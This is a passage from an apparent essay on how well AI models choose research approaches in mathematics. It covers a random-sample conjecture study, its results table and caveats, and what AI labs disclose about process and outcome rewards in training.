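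A direct test of selection would hold the amount of work fixed. Researchers could take a project at a point like the end of session 17, when the Grothendieck system had six failures on record, and give the notes to several models and mathematicians who don't know what happened next. Each would choose a next step from the same list, which would need to include stopping to look for a common cause of the failures. The same system would then pursue every step on the list with the same budget. A model has good judgement to the extent that its choices succeed more often than random ones. The projects would have to be unpublished, since newer models may have read how the Grothendieck case ended.

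### Two hundred conjectures chosen at random

Successful results attract attention, so a list of them is weak evidence of how often models succeed. One remedy is to choose the problems in advance. In February 2026, a group of mathematicians released ten unpublished research problems under the name First Proof. OpenAI (2026) said that at least five of its model's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. It had also believed that a sixth was correct, but now considers it wrong.

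In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a larger and more varied sample. They gathered conjectures from recent mathematics papers and drew 200 at random, each from a different paper. They asked a model to prove or refute each one, then gave the unresolved conjectures to a stronger model along with the earlier attempts.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples proposed | Proofs proposed |
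|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 |

The models proposed answers to 125 of the 200 conjectures in the sample (62.5%). A fresh copy of the same model accepted 84% of these answers, or about 105, which is just over half the sample. The first pass typically cost about a dollar, and each of the other passes cost less than two dollars.

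Jenne and colleagues warn against reading these figures as the share of open problems solved. The model that checked an answer may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote it. Some counterexamples worked only because an assumption was missing, and one of these was the trivial group, which has a single element. Later papers had already proved some of the conjectures. In the first two passes, the reviewing model classed about 60% of the accepted counterexamples as ones a specialist would routinely try. Although the sample is free of selection, the true success rate is unknown and probably below half.

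It is also much higher than the 9% in OpenAI's release, mainly because the problems differ. OpenAI chose well-known open problems, whereas a conjecture in a recent paper may be one that nobody has seriously tried to solve.

The failed attempts are more informative about judgement than the success rate is. They typically contained five to eight statements with proofs, and they read as if the model had nearly finished. But neither the number of these statements nor the length of an attempt predicted whether the next pass would succeed. A PRM that rewarded each newly proved lemma would have rewarded many of these attempts without bringing the models closer to an answer. The fourteen Grothendieck sessions that collected special cases went wrong in much the same way.

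A smaller model had rated beforehand how likely each conjecture was to be resolved soon. Its ratings averaged 0.34 for conjectures that the solvers went on to prove and 0.26 for those they left unresolved. The ratings of the two groups overlapped a lot, so they were only weakly predictive.

In the third pass, a stronger model could keep or drop an approach that had already failed twice. Seven of its eleven proofs built on the earlier work, and four took a different approach. This looks like reasonable control, since neither persisting nor switching was right every time, but the model had been instructed not to trust the earlier attempts and to try a materially different route if one failed. People had needed to tell the Grothendieck system something similar.

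### What laboratories disclose about training

OpenAI has published little that connects its models' judgement to step-level feedback. When one of its models reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time for each problem. According to The Decoder, they did not share the technical details. In an interview with Scientific American, they said only that the training rewarded good behaviour and penalised bad behaviour, which fits both outcome supervision and process supervision. Google said it had trained its 2025 olympiad model with new reinforcement learning techniques and data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, but such data need not include a reward for each step. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparable account for the Claude models behind the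 2026 results.

DeepSeek has been more open. It had dropped PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1, but a reward for correct final answers can't teach a model to write sound proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) describes a model that reads a whole proof, lists its problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model checks whether the listed problems are real. The model that writes the proofs receives the score as a reward, plus another reward for assessing its own proof accurately. After training, it reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad problems.

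This reward depends on the reasoning as well as the result, so it is closer to process supervision than a reward based on an answer key. But the policy gets one score for the whole proof. A rigorous proof gets full marks even if it is needlessly long, while a promising approach with a fatal gap gets nothing. Rewarding the policy for finding faults in its own work may teach it to notice that an argument has failed, but doesn't directly teach it to notice that six arguments have failed for the same reason.

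Google DeepMind has also described in detail how it trained AlphaProof, which learns from completed proofs and disproofs. None of these published methods rewards a model for choosing a good approach before the outcome is known. The models could still have learned to choose good approaches through outcome rewards alone, because rewarding successful attempts also reinforces the choices that led to them. Good choices in the 2026 results are therefore not evidence that step labels work.

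Li and colleagues' system executed plans much better than it chose them, and they suggest that a lack of suitable training explains the gap. Textbooks and papers are full of finished arguments, and a program can often score an answer or a formal proof automatically. But papers rarely record the approaches their authors abandoned or why they changed direction. Liu makes the related point that rewards are a problem in research because it is hard to tell whether a partial result is meaningful. The explanation from Li and colleagues is plausible but untested, since they used commercial models and did not train any themselves.

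They propose training and testing models on records of research in progress, including failed approaches and strategic decisions. These records would contain information about which approaches are promising, which correctness labels leave out, but they would take a long time to collect. The Grothendieck project, for example, took more than five weeks and produced only three major changes of direction.
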